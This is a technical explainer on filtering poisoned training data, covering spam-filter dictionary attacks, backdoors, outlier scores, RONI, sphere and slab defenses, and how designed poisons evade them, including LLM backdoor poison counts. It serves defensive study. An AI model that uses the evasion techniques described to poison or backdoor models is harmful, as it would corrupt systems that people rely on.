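# Removing poisoned training points by outlier, loss and training-dynamics filtering

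## What a poisoning filter does and how to tell whether it works

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting machine-learning model makes more mistakes or has a hidden behaviour. These examples are called poisons, and their share of the training set is the poison rate. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, to 2006.

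One family of defenses against poisoning filters the training data. Before the final training run, the defender scores every training point by how unusual it looks and removes the points with the highest scores. Researchers also call this data sanitization. The idea and many of the algorithms are simple, but judging whether a filter works takes more care, because an attack can still succeed after the filter removes nearly all the poison.

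### How poison gets into a spam classifier

A program that sorts mail into spam and legitimate messages is a classifier: it assigns each input to a class. It learns from messages that people have already labelled. SpamBayes, an open-source program with over 700,000 downloads, does this by counting words. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how to turn that counting against its users. For each word $w$, SpamBayes computes a raw spam score

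$$P_S(w) = \frac{q_S(w)}{q_S(w) + q_H(w)}$$

where $q_S(w)$ is the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain $w$, and $q_H(w)$ is the same share for the legitimate messages. The program then corrects the score for rare words and combines the most telling words into one number between 0 and 1 for the whole message. By default, anything above 0.9 is spam, anything up to 0.15 is legitimate, and the rest is "unsure".

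Suppose an organisation retrains its spam classifier every week on all the mail it received. An attacker can then poison the classifier just by sending mail. Nelson and colleagues wrote messages that each contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. Recipients correctly label these messages as spam, so every word in them now counts as a word that spam contains. For example, if a word appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 5,000 spam messages (invented counts), 101 dictionary messages raise its spam score from 0.17 to 0.69. The scores of nearly all ordinary English words rise in the same way. In the experiments, adding 101 such messages, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, pushed so much legitimate mail into the spam and unsure categories that most users would have had no reason to keep the program.

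Attackers can also poison the labels. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described spammers who reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam" to shift what its classifier accepted. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. NIST lists a few other documented cases, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and a ransomware family that evaded classification after someone submitted many near-copies of it to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In all of these cases, the operators kept updating a released model on new data from outside.

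### What the attacker wants, and what the labels look like

The dictionary attack is indiscriminate, meaning it raises the model's error on ordinary inputs in general. Nelson and colleagues also tried a targeted attack, which makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs. In their example, a contractor sends a customer spam full of words that a rival's bid will probably contain, so that the bid lands in the customer's spam folder. When the attacker sent 300 messages and correctly guessed only 30% of the target's words, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the 20 targeted messages.

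A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, describes the standard example, a road-sign detector that works well in most circumstances but reads a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carries the trigger. The attacker plants this backdoor by adding the trigger to a small number of training images and labelling them "speed limit".

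Those images and the misreported Gmail messages are dirty-label poisons, since their labels are wrong for their content. A clean-label poison has a label that a human reviewer would accept. Clean-label poisoning matters wherever the attacker supplies the data and somebody else labels it. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a scanning platform but antivirus products label it. The tactic is older than the term. Nelson's dictionary messages were clean-label poisons by this definition, because they really were spam. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisons than dirty-label ones.

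### Loss, gradients and features

Most filters score a point by something that a model computes about it. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. The loss says how badly the model fits one example, and training changes the parameters to lower the average loss. For a linear classifier with labels $y = +1$ (spam) and $y = -1$ (legitimate), a common choice is the hinge loss

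$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = \max(0,\; 1 - y\langle\theta, x\rangle)$$

where $x$ is the message as a list of numbers and $\langle\theta, x\rangle$ is their weighted sum. A spam message with a sum of 2 has a loss of 0. If the sum is $-0.5$, the model leans the wrong way and the loss is 1.5.

Training moves the parameters in small steps, each in the direction opposite to the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter. A per-example gradient is computed from a single example, so it determines the direction and size of the change that example would produce by itself. With the hinge loss, an example with zero loss produces no change, while any other example moves the parameters along $y\,x$. A point with very large values in $x$ therefore moves the parameters more than its neighbours do, which is one reason attackers favour extreme points and filters look for them.

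An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Neural networks usually train for many epochs, and an example's loss trajectory is the sequence of its loss values from epoch to epoch. For an image, a network's second-to-last layer typically produces a list of a few hundred numbers, and all such lists together make up the feature space. Two photographs that differ in nearly every pixel can lie close together in feature space if the network treats them alike. Conversely, as Cinà and colleagues explain, a change too small for a person to notice can move an image a long way in feature space, even on top of an image from another class, and attackers use this.

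### Score, threshold, removal, retraining

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave filtering its compact formal statement. The defender holds a clean set $\mathcal{D}_c$ and a poisoned set $\mathcal{D}_p$, mixed together and unmarked. The filter defines a feasible set $\mathcal{F}$, the points it will tolerate, and the defender trains only on those:

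$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,(\mathcal{D}_c \cup \mathcal{D}_p)\,\cap\,\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

In practice, $\mathcal{F}$ nearly always uses a score $s(x,y)$ and a threshold $\tau$. The defender scores every point, picks $\tau$, deletes the points with $s(x,y) > \tau$ and trains a new model on the rest. If the scoring needed a model, the defender discards that model because it has learned from the poison.

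A filter can score points using the data alone, for example by measuring how far each point lies from the centroid of its class, the average of all points with that label. This needs no neural network and can run before any training starts. Other filters train a model on the whole suspect set, poison included, and score each point by its loss, gradient or position in feature space. This can work because a model that has learned a trigger may treat triggered images differently from clean ones. A third kind of filter logs each example's loss over the epochs and looks for points that the model learned suspiciously early or kept forgetting.

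These filters rely on an assumption, stated by Cinà and colleagues, that poisons must differ from the other training points to have any effect, and so should show up as outliers. It is hard to dispute that poisons must differ, but they can differ in a way that the filter's score does not measure. The dictionary messages made up 1 or 2% of the messages, but at 2% the version of the attack built from an ordinary dictionary contained about seven times as many words as all the other mail combined. A filter that counted words would have found them immediately, but one that counted messages per sender might have found nothing. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, conclude that most training-time defenses remain largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoors, whose poisons look statistically normal.

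### Measuring success

Evaluating a filter requires measuring both how well it detects poisons and how the retrained model behaves, but papers do not always report both. For detection, the true positive rate is the share of poisons the filter caught, and the false positive rate is the share of clean points it removed by mistake. For the retrained model, clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs, and attack success rate is how often the attacker's intended behaviour appears.

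Clean accuracy alone is almost no help in detecting a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors on small images of handwritten digits and clothing, and they succeeded between 96.7% and 100% of the time under every condition tested. Clean accuracy changed by little more than one percentage point on the digits, and the largest drop on the clothing images was 3.3 points, with a fifth of the data poisoned. Indiscriminate attacks are easier to notice because they are designed to lower clean accuracy.

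Suppose a training set has 50,000 points, 1% of them poisoned. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned points and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones sounds good.

| | Poison | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |
| Removed | 450 | 2,475 | 2,925 |
| Left for retraining | 50 | 47,025 | 47,075 |

Only about 15% of what the filter removes is poison. The reason is the base rate: clean points outnumber poisons 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the clean side produces far more removals than a high success rate on the poison side. If $p$ is the poison rate, the poison share among the removed points is

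$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With the same filter and 10% poison, the share would be two thirds. At 0.1% it would be under 2%. For half of the removals to be poison at a rate of 1%, the filter could flag no more than about 0.9% of the clean points. Losing 2,475 clean points out of 49,500 may cost little accuracy overall. Those points are not a random sample, though. They are the ones that looked unusual, and a dataset's rare but legitimate cases are likely to be among them.

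The 50 poisons left over are the more serious problem, because a backdoor can work with that few. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) tested an attack that carefully chose which images to poison in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With no defense, the backdoor worked 98.4% of the time with 500 poisons (1% of the training set) and 91.8% of the time with only 50.

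The comparison isn't exact, since the 50 poisoned points that survive a filter are the most normal-looking of the 500 and may be weaker than 50 the attacker chose. Other attacks need far more poison. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), 5% poisoned images were too few to reach roughly 90% attack success in the example settings, while 10% were enough. A filter that removed only half the poison would have brought that attack below the 90% standard.

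A filter therefore stops an attack only if fewer poisons survive than the attack needs. If $k$ poisons suffice and the attacker inserts $m$, the filter has to catch more than a share $1 - k/m$ of them. For $k = 50$ and $m = 500$ that is 90%, and if the attacker inserts 1,000 it rises to 95%. An attack does not necessarily need more poisons when the dataset is larger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) includes tests in which a language model was trained further on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, attack success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisons. In the largest set that is less than 0.1% of the data, and a filter with the error rates above would discard some 5,000 clean examples to remove about 80 poisons. The number needed did depend on the size of the training steps. In the 1,000-example runs it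 ranged from 20 poisons with the largest steps to 90 with the smallest.

For these reasons, *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) uses separate criteria for detectors and defenses. A detector succeeds if it catches more than 80% of the poisons, but a defense succeeds only if attack success falls below 20%. A filter could meet the first criterion and fail the second. Removing 80% of 500 poisons leaves 100, and 100 poisons gave 93.6% attack success in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The most informative tests run the whole process, as in *IBD-PSC* (2024), which trains on suspect data, filters it, retrains, and reports the detection rates along with the new model's accuracy and attack success.

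### What the defender may assume

Two filters with the same detection figures can differ greatly in what they require from the defender. Some need a trusted sample, a set of examples the defender knows to be clean, as a reference for normal data. Bursztein recommends that every operator keep a curated "golden dataset" of this sort and not launch a classifier that fails on it. This is feasible for mail but harder when the training set comes from the open web and nobody has checked any of it by hand.

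Many filters also need the poison rate, because they use it to compute a fixed number of points to remove. Experimenters know the rate because they planted the poison, but a real defender has to guess it. Someone who budgets for 1% when the true rate is 5% will remove 500 points from a set of 50,000 and leave at least 2,000 poisons behind, however good the filter's scores are. The rate also depends on which samples are counted. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tests attacks on networks that compute with timed pulses. On one dataset, the attack poisoned 592 samples, 10% of a single class, but the filters examined a pool of those 592 and only 3,000 clean samples from the same class. The rate in that pool was about 16.5%, and one filter's removal budget was based on it.

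A test of a filter also depends on how much the attacker is assumed to know. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes attackers who have only the training data, attackers who also know the model and the training procedure, and attackers who have the test data as well. Steinhardt and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the clean data and the defender's entire algorithm, including the filter, because security should not depend on secrecy. A spammer probably knows much less, but a test against an attacker who doesn't know about the filter mostly measures how well it stops past attacks. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) instead designs its poisons to pass the filter. In its tests, attacks that only flipped labels were much less effective than attacks that also chose the inputs.

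An attacker who knows the filter can also poison the filter itself. If the defender computes each centroid from the suspect data, enough poison shifts the centroid towards the attacker's points, and the feasible set moves with it. To separate this weakness from the others, Steinhardt and colleagues also study an oracle filter, which uses the true centroids. Nobody can build one in practice, but it serves as a best case. If an attack gets past the oracle filter, estimating the centroids more carefully won't stop it.

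## Anomaly detectors on the raw data, from 2008

An anomaly detector learns what normal data looks like and flags anything else. Network security teams use these detectors to catch attacks that nobody has described yet, and train them on traffic recorded from their own network. That traffic usually contains some attacks, which the detector learns as normal and later misses. Nobody can check millions of packets by hand, so the defender needs an automatic way to remove the attacks before training.

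### Letting slices of traffic vote

In 2008 Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, worked out such a method, extending a shorter proposal they had made a year earlier in *Data Sanitization*. It relies on timing. Ordinary traffic recurs all the time, while a particular attack tends to show up for a few hours or days and then disappear. The method has four steps:

1. Cut the recorded traffic into slices of a few hours and train a separate small detector, a "micro-model", on each slice.
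2. Run every packet of a second stretch of traffic through all $N$ micro-models. Micro-model $i$ gives packet $P_j$ the label $L_{j,i} = 1$ if the packet is abnormal compared with slice $i$, and 0 otherwise.
3. Average the labels, $\text{SCORE}(P_j) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_{j,i}$, where $w_i$ is either 1 or the number of packets in slice $i$, and $W$ is the sum of the weights.
4. Remove every packet whose score exceeds a threshold $V$ and train the final detector on the rest.

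An attack confined to one slice poisons one micro-model, and the others outvote it. With equal weights, the vote can work only if the share of poisoned micro-models is below $1 - V$, which is 65% for $V = 0.35$.

Cretu and colleagues tried this on 500 hours of real traffic from three hosts, about four million packets. They trained 100 three-hour micro-models on the first 300 hours, had them vote on the next 100 hours, and used the last 100 hours as the test. They used two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, which examine short byte sequences in packets. Sanitization raised the share of attack packets that Anagram caught from none to all on every host, with false alarms between 0.10% and 0.34% of packets. Payl improved less, with detection rates rising from 0% to 77%, from 40% to 61% and from 64% to 87%. Its false alarms also rose on two of the hosts, in one case from 0.8% to 6.6%. These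 results are for the best voting thresholds, and the attacks that occurred naturally in the traffic were a handful of exploits against one forum program.

They also found an attack that defeated their own method. When they put the same attack packet into every slice and into the second stretch of traffic, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, because an attack repeated for weeks can come to look normal. To fix this, they let sites exchange models of the traffic each had thrown out, so that one site could remove what another had recognised as an attack. This brought detection back to 100% on all three hosts, in tests where only one host at a time was poisoned. The quick version took under half a minute but roughly doubled the false alarms, because traffic that is odd at one site may be ordinary at another. A version that rechecked every packet avoided the extra false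 alarms but took 11 to 33 minutes.

### Rejecting messages that do harm

The spam-filter defense that Nelson and colleagues published in the same year, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), ignores how unusual a message looks. It measures what happens to the classifier when it trains on the message. To judge a message $Q$, the defender draws 20 training messages $T$ and 50 validation messages $V$ from the existing mail, trains one classifier on $T$ and another on $T$ plus $Q$, and compares their mistakes on $V$. The impact is the average change over five such draws:

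$$\text{impact}(Q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5}\big[\text{errors}_{V_t}(T_t \cup \{Q\}) - \text{errors}_{V_t}(T_t)\big]$$

If adding $Q$ clearly raises the errors, the defender leaves it out of the training set.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the classifier recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the validation set. The most harmful ordinary spam reduced it by 4.4, so any cut-off between the two numbers catches all the attack messages and no ordinary ones. They called the experiment preliminary. The tiny training sets make the two kinds of message much easier to separate, because a single message makes up almost 5% of a set of 21 but would have far less effect on an inbox of 10,000.

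RONI failed against the targeted attack, which was meant to send a rival's bid to the spam folder. The attack messages affect only an email that hasn't arrived yet, so they hardly change the errors on the validation set. RONI would probably miss a backdoor for the same reason, because the validation messages don't contain the trigger. The method would also take a lot of compute with a neural network. A word-counting filter trains on 21 messages almost instantly, but a neural network needs far more data per run, and five extra runs for each of 50,000 points would come to 250,000 runs.

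### Four general outlier scores

Most later filters on raw data use general-purpose outlier scores, which need neither timestamps nor a trained classifier. In the formulas below, $D$ is a set of reference points, usually those with the same label as the point being scored, $x$, and $d$ is Euclidean distance.

**Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.** The score is

$$s_{k}(x) = d(x, x_{(k)})$$

where $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest point to $x$ in $D$, and $k$ is often 5. The assumption is that a clean point has at least $k$ others nearby and a poison does not. Unlike distance to a centroid, the score copes with a class that consists of several separate clumps. But if $D$ is the suspect data itself, an attacker can insert $k+1$ identical poisons, and each of them has a score of zero. Tight clusters of this kind are how the attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization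 Defenses* later got past such filters.

**Residual after projection.** Subtract the mean $\mu$ from every point and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds the directions in which the data varies most. If the columns of $V_K$ are the top $K$ of these directions, the score is

$$s_{K}(x) = \big\| (I - V_K V_K^\top)(x - \mu) \big\|^2$$

which is the squared length of whatever part of $x$ the main directions leave unexplained. The assumption is that clean data lies close to a flat, low-dimensional surface. Traffic volumes in a large network roughly satisfy it, because many links carry the same flows and rise and fall together, so a sudden flood on one flow leaves a large residual.

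The weakness is that the points also determine the main directions. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), an attacker at one compromised entry point adds junk traffic of strongly varying volume before the real attack. This turns one of the main directions towards the flow that the attacker plans to flood, so the flood leaves only a small residual. The junk traffic could raise the chance of evading detection sixfold. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues responded in *Antidote* (2009) with a detector that estimates the main directions robustly, so that a limited amount of extreme traffic has less influence on them.

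**Local outlier factor.** This score compares how crowded the surroundings of $x$ are with how crowded the surroundings of its neighbours are. Let $N_k(x)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$. The local density is

$$\rho(x) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in N_k(x)} \max\{s_k(x'),\, d(x,x')\}\right)^{-1}$$

and the score is

$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in N_k(x)} \frac{\rho(x')}{\rho(x)}$$

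A value near 1 means $x$ is in about as dense a region as its neighbours, and a value of 3 means their regions are three times as dense. Clean data can therefore contain both tight and loose clusters without being flagged, as long as density changes gradually within each. A tight clump of more than $k$ poisons again looks normal.

**Isolation forest.** This method uses no distances. It builds many random trees. Each tree picks a feature at random, splits the points at a random value of that feature, and carries on with the two halves until every point is alone. Unusual points tend to end up alone after few splits. If $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of splits over all the trees and each tree uses $n$ points, then

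$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{i} - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

where $c(n)$ is the depth one would expect for a typical point. For $n = 256$ it is about 10.2, so a point that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5 and one that takes only 4 scores 0.76. The assumption is that poisons are few and have extreme values in individual features. With thousands of features, most random splits fall on features where the poison is perfectly ordinary.

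### Why distances blur in high dimensions

Scores that rely on distance work less well in high dimensions. Suppose each clean point has $d$ independent, normally distributed features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance between two such points averages $2d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8d}$. The spread relative to the average is therefore $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 100% for two features but only about 5% for the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit. With that many features, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours are almost equally far away.

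Shifting one feature of a poisoned point by five standard deviations adds 25 on average to its squared distance from any clean point. With two features, squared distances average 4 with a standard deviation of 4, so the poison stands out. With 784 features, they average 1,568 with a standard deviation of 79, and the extra 25 is too small to notice. Real pixels are strongly correlated, so the extra features hide a poison less in actual images than in this calculation, but a small trigger patch still changes only a few pixels out of hundreds or thousands. This is one reason later filters compute the same scores on a network's internal features.

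### Detectors trained on trusted data

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, found that such scores can still work well against one kind of indiscriminate attack on linear classifiers. The attacker starts with a few mislabelled examples and repeatedly shifts each one in whatever direction most increases the classifier's error on a validation set, retraining the classifier along the way. Researchers called such attacks "optimal", but nothing in the procedure keeps the poisons close to real data. In an example with two features, both restricted to values between −4 and 4, the poison moved to the edge of the permitted square.

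The defense starts from a trusted sample, split by class. The defender computes an outlier score for every trusted point and sets a threshold for each class, for example at the 99th percentile of the trusted scores. The defender then removes every new point that scores above the threshold for its label. A 99th-percentile threshold removes about 1% of the clean points, and the defender does not have to guess the poison rate.

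They tested it on Spambase, a collection of emails described by 54 word features, and on handwritten sevens and ones from the MNIST digit collection. One of the detectors was a one-class support vector machine, which learns a plane with most of the trusted points on one side. The table gives the classifier's error rate with thresholds at the 99th percentile.

| | Spambase | MNIST, 7 vs 1 |
|---|---|---|
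| No poison, no filter | 0.112 | 0.037 |
| 20% poison, no filter | 0.195 | 0.391 |
| 20% poison, 5th nearest neighbour | 0.114 | 0.070 |
| 20% poison, local outlier factor | 0.111 | 0.079 |
| 20% poison, one-class support vector machine | 0.137 | 0.078 |

On the emails, two of the filters undid essentially all of the damage. On the digits they prevented most of it, but the error was still about twice the clean level. Local outlier factor also became fragile on the digits. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, its error was 0.155, against 0.079 for the nearest-neighbour filter. Paudice and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating density in so many dimensions.

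Paudice and colleagues describe the trusted sample as a small fraction of the data, but they used 200 trusted emails to protect a training set of 200, and 800 trusted digits to protect 800. A defender with that much trusted data could have trained the classifier on it alone and ignored the suspect points. The filter is worth using only if a small trusted sample can protect a much larger training set, which they did not test.

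They also tried a cruder attack that flips the labels of randomly chosen training points. Without filtering, it does slightly less harm than the optimal attack. On Spambase, with 20% poison, it raised the error to 0.180. A filter based on the nearest of 20 sampled trusted points reduced this only to 0.149, compared with 0.116 under the optimal attack, so random label flipping did more damage once the filter was in place. The flipped emails are real emails, and many of them lie close to genuine emails of their new class.

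Without a trusted sample, the detector itself can learn from poisoned data. *Defending OC SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* studies this problem in intrusion detectors built on the one-class support vector machine. Poisoning cut their accuracy to 0.5 in most settings. Filtering the training data with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions and treats isolated ones as noise, restored accuracy to near or above its original value.

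### Poisons in the middle of the wrong class

Beta Poisoning is an indiscriminate attack on linear classifiers that avoids outliers. The attacker combines a few real examples from one class, the target class, into a new point $x_p = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, optimizing the weights $\beta_i$ to make $x_p$ as typical of the target class as possible. The attacker then gives $x_p$ the label of the other class. Repeating this produces a tight cluster of mislabelled points near the target class's centroid, so a linear boundary can no longer separate the two classes.

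A nearest-neighbour filter of the usual kind would keep these poisons, because they have very close neighbours. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, turned the rule round and proposed four filters:

- The proximity rule flags a point if its average distance to the nearest 10% of the dataset is *below* a threshold.
- The neighbourhood rule takes the majority label among a point's nearest neighbours, and again among twice as many neighbours, and flags the point if the two majorities differ.
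- The clustering rule measures how far each point with the non-target label lies from the target class's centroid, groups these distances with the k-means algorithm, and flags the group with the smallest distances.
- The mean-distance rule does the same with a fixed threshold in place of the clustering.

The tests used pairs of classes, fours against sixes from MNIST and airplanes against ships from CIFAR-10, with 20% poison. The proximity and mean-distance rules caught every poisoned point and flagged no clean ones on either dataset. The clustering rule also caught every poisoned point, and 95% of the points it flagged on CIFAR-10 were poisoned. The neighbourhood rule caught at least 98%, but only 55% of the points it flagged on MNIST and 62% on CIFAR-10 were poisoned. In a preliminary run on CIFAR-100, a harder image set with 100 classes, the first three rules still caught 97 to 98% of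 the poisoned points with almost no false alarms, but only 39% of the points flagged by the neighbourhood rule were poisoned.

These figures are close to a best case because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the thresholds that gave the highest detection accuracy, which a defender can't do without knowing which points are poisoned. For the proximity rule, thresholds between 3 and 5 worked well, while lower ones missed poisons and higher ones flagged clean points. The centroid-based rules also require the defender to know which class the attacker is targeting.

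The proximity rule also depends on the poison rate. At 20% poison, the nearest 10% of the dataset to a poisoned point can consist entirely of other poisons, so the average distance is tiny. At 1%, at least nine in ten of those neighbours would be clean, and the rule would be much less informative unless the defender also shrank the neighbourhood. The study reports only detection figures, not the accuracy of a retrained classifier, and leaves attacks designed to evade the four rules to future work. An attacker might, for example, spread the poisons out a little, though each one would then look somewhat less typical.

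## Sphere and slab defenses for linear classifiers, 2017–2018

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore took two filters simple enough to analyse mathematically and used them to calculate an upper limit on the damage any attack could do to a given dataset. Both filters need only the centroid of each class.

### The two filters

For a point with label $y$, let $\mu_y$ be the centroid of its own class and $\mu_{-y}$ the centroid of the other class. The two filters keep these points:

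$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{sphere}} = \{(x,y) : \|x-\mu_y\|_2 \le r_y\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{slab}} = \{(x,y) : |\langle x-\mu_y,\; \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y\}$$

The sphere filter removes points that lie farther than $r_y$ from their class centroid. The slab filter measures only how far a point lies from its own centroid along the line through the two centroids. It multiplies this distance by the distance between the centroids and removes the point if the result exceeds $s_y$. The defender sets both limits, usually so that a fixed share of the data falls outside them.

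Suppose the centroids are $(2,0)$ for the positive class and $(-2,0)$ for the negative class, with a sphere radius of 2 and a slab limit of 4. The centroids are 4 apart, so the slab score is four times the horizontal distance between a point and its centroid. A positive point passes the slab filter if its first coordinate is between 1 and 3.

| Positive point | Distance from centroid | Sphere | Slab score | Slab |
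|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 3 | removes it | 0 | keeps it |
| (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | keeps it | 6 | removes it |
| (2.5, 1) | 1.1 | keeps it | 2 | keeps it |

The sphere and slab filters block different kinds of harm. With the hinge loss, an example that the model fits badly moves the parameters along $yx$. The slab filter alone would let through a positive point at $(2, 1000)$, which would push the classifier hard towards using the second coordinate, although that coordinate is unrelated to the class. A sphere filter of radius 4 alone would let through a positive point at $(-1.5, 0)$, which lies among the negative points and would push the first weight in the wrong direction. The slab filter gives this point a score of 14 and removes it.

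### Results with the true centroids

Steinhardt and colleagues first applied the sphere and slab filters together in an oracle setting, where the defender knows the true centroids. They set each filter's limit so that it alone would discard 30% of the clean points. The model was a linear support vector machine, trained with the hinge loss.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested two image tasks on which earlier attacks had succeeded against undefended classifiers. MNIST-1-7 involves telling handwritten ones from sevens. Dogfish is a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 numbers from an existing image network. The attacker could add up to 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. The researchers call this 30% poison, although the poisoned points make up at most 23% of the mixed training set.

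None of their attacks raised the error on either task above 4%, compared with about 1% on clean data. The calculated upper limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. These limits assume that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data and that deleting clean outliers does little harm. The second assumption favors a filter that removes 30% or more of the clean data, because the calculation treats all of that data as kept.

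The same two filters did badly on text. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the poisoned reviews had to contain each word a whole number of times. A set of Enron emails, sorted into spam and legitimate messages, was also much easier to attack than the images. On both text datasets, the attack did far less damage than the calculated upper limit, so a stronger attack might exist.

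### Why text is harder to protect

Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of features. The IMDB reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. Each irrelevant word enlarges the feasible set without moving the two classes further apart.

Suppose the data has $d$ independent features, each varying around its class average with a standard deviation of 1. A clean point then lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from its class centroid, so the sphere needs a radius of roughly $\sqrt{d}$ to keep ordinary points. With 10,000 features, the radius is about 100. If the classes differ in only a few features, their centroids might be just 4 apart. A sphere of radius 100 around one centroid then contains the other, and it hardly matters which centroid the filter measures from.

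The slab filter still limits displacement along the line between the centroids, but it does not constrain the other 9,999 directions. A clean review is at a distance of 100 from its class centroid because it differs by about 1 on each of 10,000 features. A poisoned review can be just as far away while differing on only one. If that feature is an irrelevant word, the classifier learns to give the word a large weight, which pushes every ordinary review containing it towards one class.

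The classes in MNIST-1-7 are far apart compared with the variation within each class, so poisoned points that stay within the sphere and slab limits can do little harm.

### When the poison moves the centroid

In practice the defender has to estimate the centroids from the suspect data. Take 100 clean positive points with their centroid at $(2,0)$, and add ten poisons with positive labels at $(-9,0)$. The new centroid is

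$$\frac{100\cdot(2,0) + 10\cdot(-9,0)}{110} = (1,0)$$

The estimated centroids are now 3 apart. With the same slab limit of 4, a positive point passes if its first coordinate is within $4/3$ of the new centroid's, which is between about $-0.33$ and $2.33$. The point $(0.5,0)$, which the slab filter used to remove, now passes, and so does a positive point at $(-0.3,0)$, on the negative side of the best boundary. The filter removes a clean positive point at $(2.5,0)$.

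The ten poisons at $(-9,0)$ would fail both filters. A defender who removed them and then computed the centroid again would undo the drift. Poisons that have to survive the sphere filter cannot move the centroid as far. If there are $\rho$ poisons for each clean point in a class, and they all lie within the radius $r$ of the estimated centroid $\hat\mu$, then

$$\|\hat\mu - \mu\| \le \rho\, r$$

because $\hat\mu$ is the balance point between the clean points and the poisons. With two classes of equal size and 5% poison, all with the same label, $\rho$ is 0.1 and the centroid can drift by at most a tenth of the radius. With 30% poison it can drift by six tenths. Where the radius is much larger than the distance between the classes, that is enough to carry one centroid past the other.

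Steinhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. When the defender estimated the centroids, the two image tasks were still safe with up to 5% poison. With 30% poison, the error on MNIST-1-7 rose to 40%, compared with about 50% for random guessing between the two digits.

| | Training examples | Features | Clean error | Error with true centroids | Error with estimated centroids |
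|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 1% | at most 4% (30% poison) | 40% (30% poison) |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% | at most 4% (30% poison) | 22% (30% poison) |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 23% (3% poison) | not tested |

Most of the damage came through the slab filter. When a centroid moves sideways, the line between the two centroids turns, and the slab filter measures in a different direction. In the MNIST-1-7 attack, the line turned so far that the slab filter accepted poisoned points well beyond the centroid of the opposite class, and the sphere filter was too loose to stop them.

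### Five filters against 3% poison

Because few attackers control 30% of a training set, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang limited the attacker to 3% in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They tested five filters, fitting each to the poisoned data and removing the 5% of each class with the highest scores. Besides the sphere and slab filters, they tested filters that score points by the distance to the fifth nearest neighbour, the residual after projection, and the loss under a model trained on all the data. The attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the defender's training procedure.

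They ran each filter separately on the same poisoned set and judged the attack by its result against the most effective one. Even against that filter, the error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails, from 12% to 29% on IMDB, and from 1% to 8% on Dogfish. On the ten-digit version of MNIST, it rose from 7.5% to 15.2% with the sphere filter and to 13.7% with the loss filter. MNIST-1-7 was barely affected, as the earlier analysis had predicted for small amounts of poison.

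None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters.

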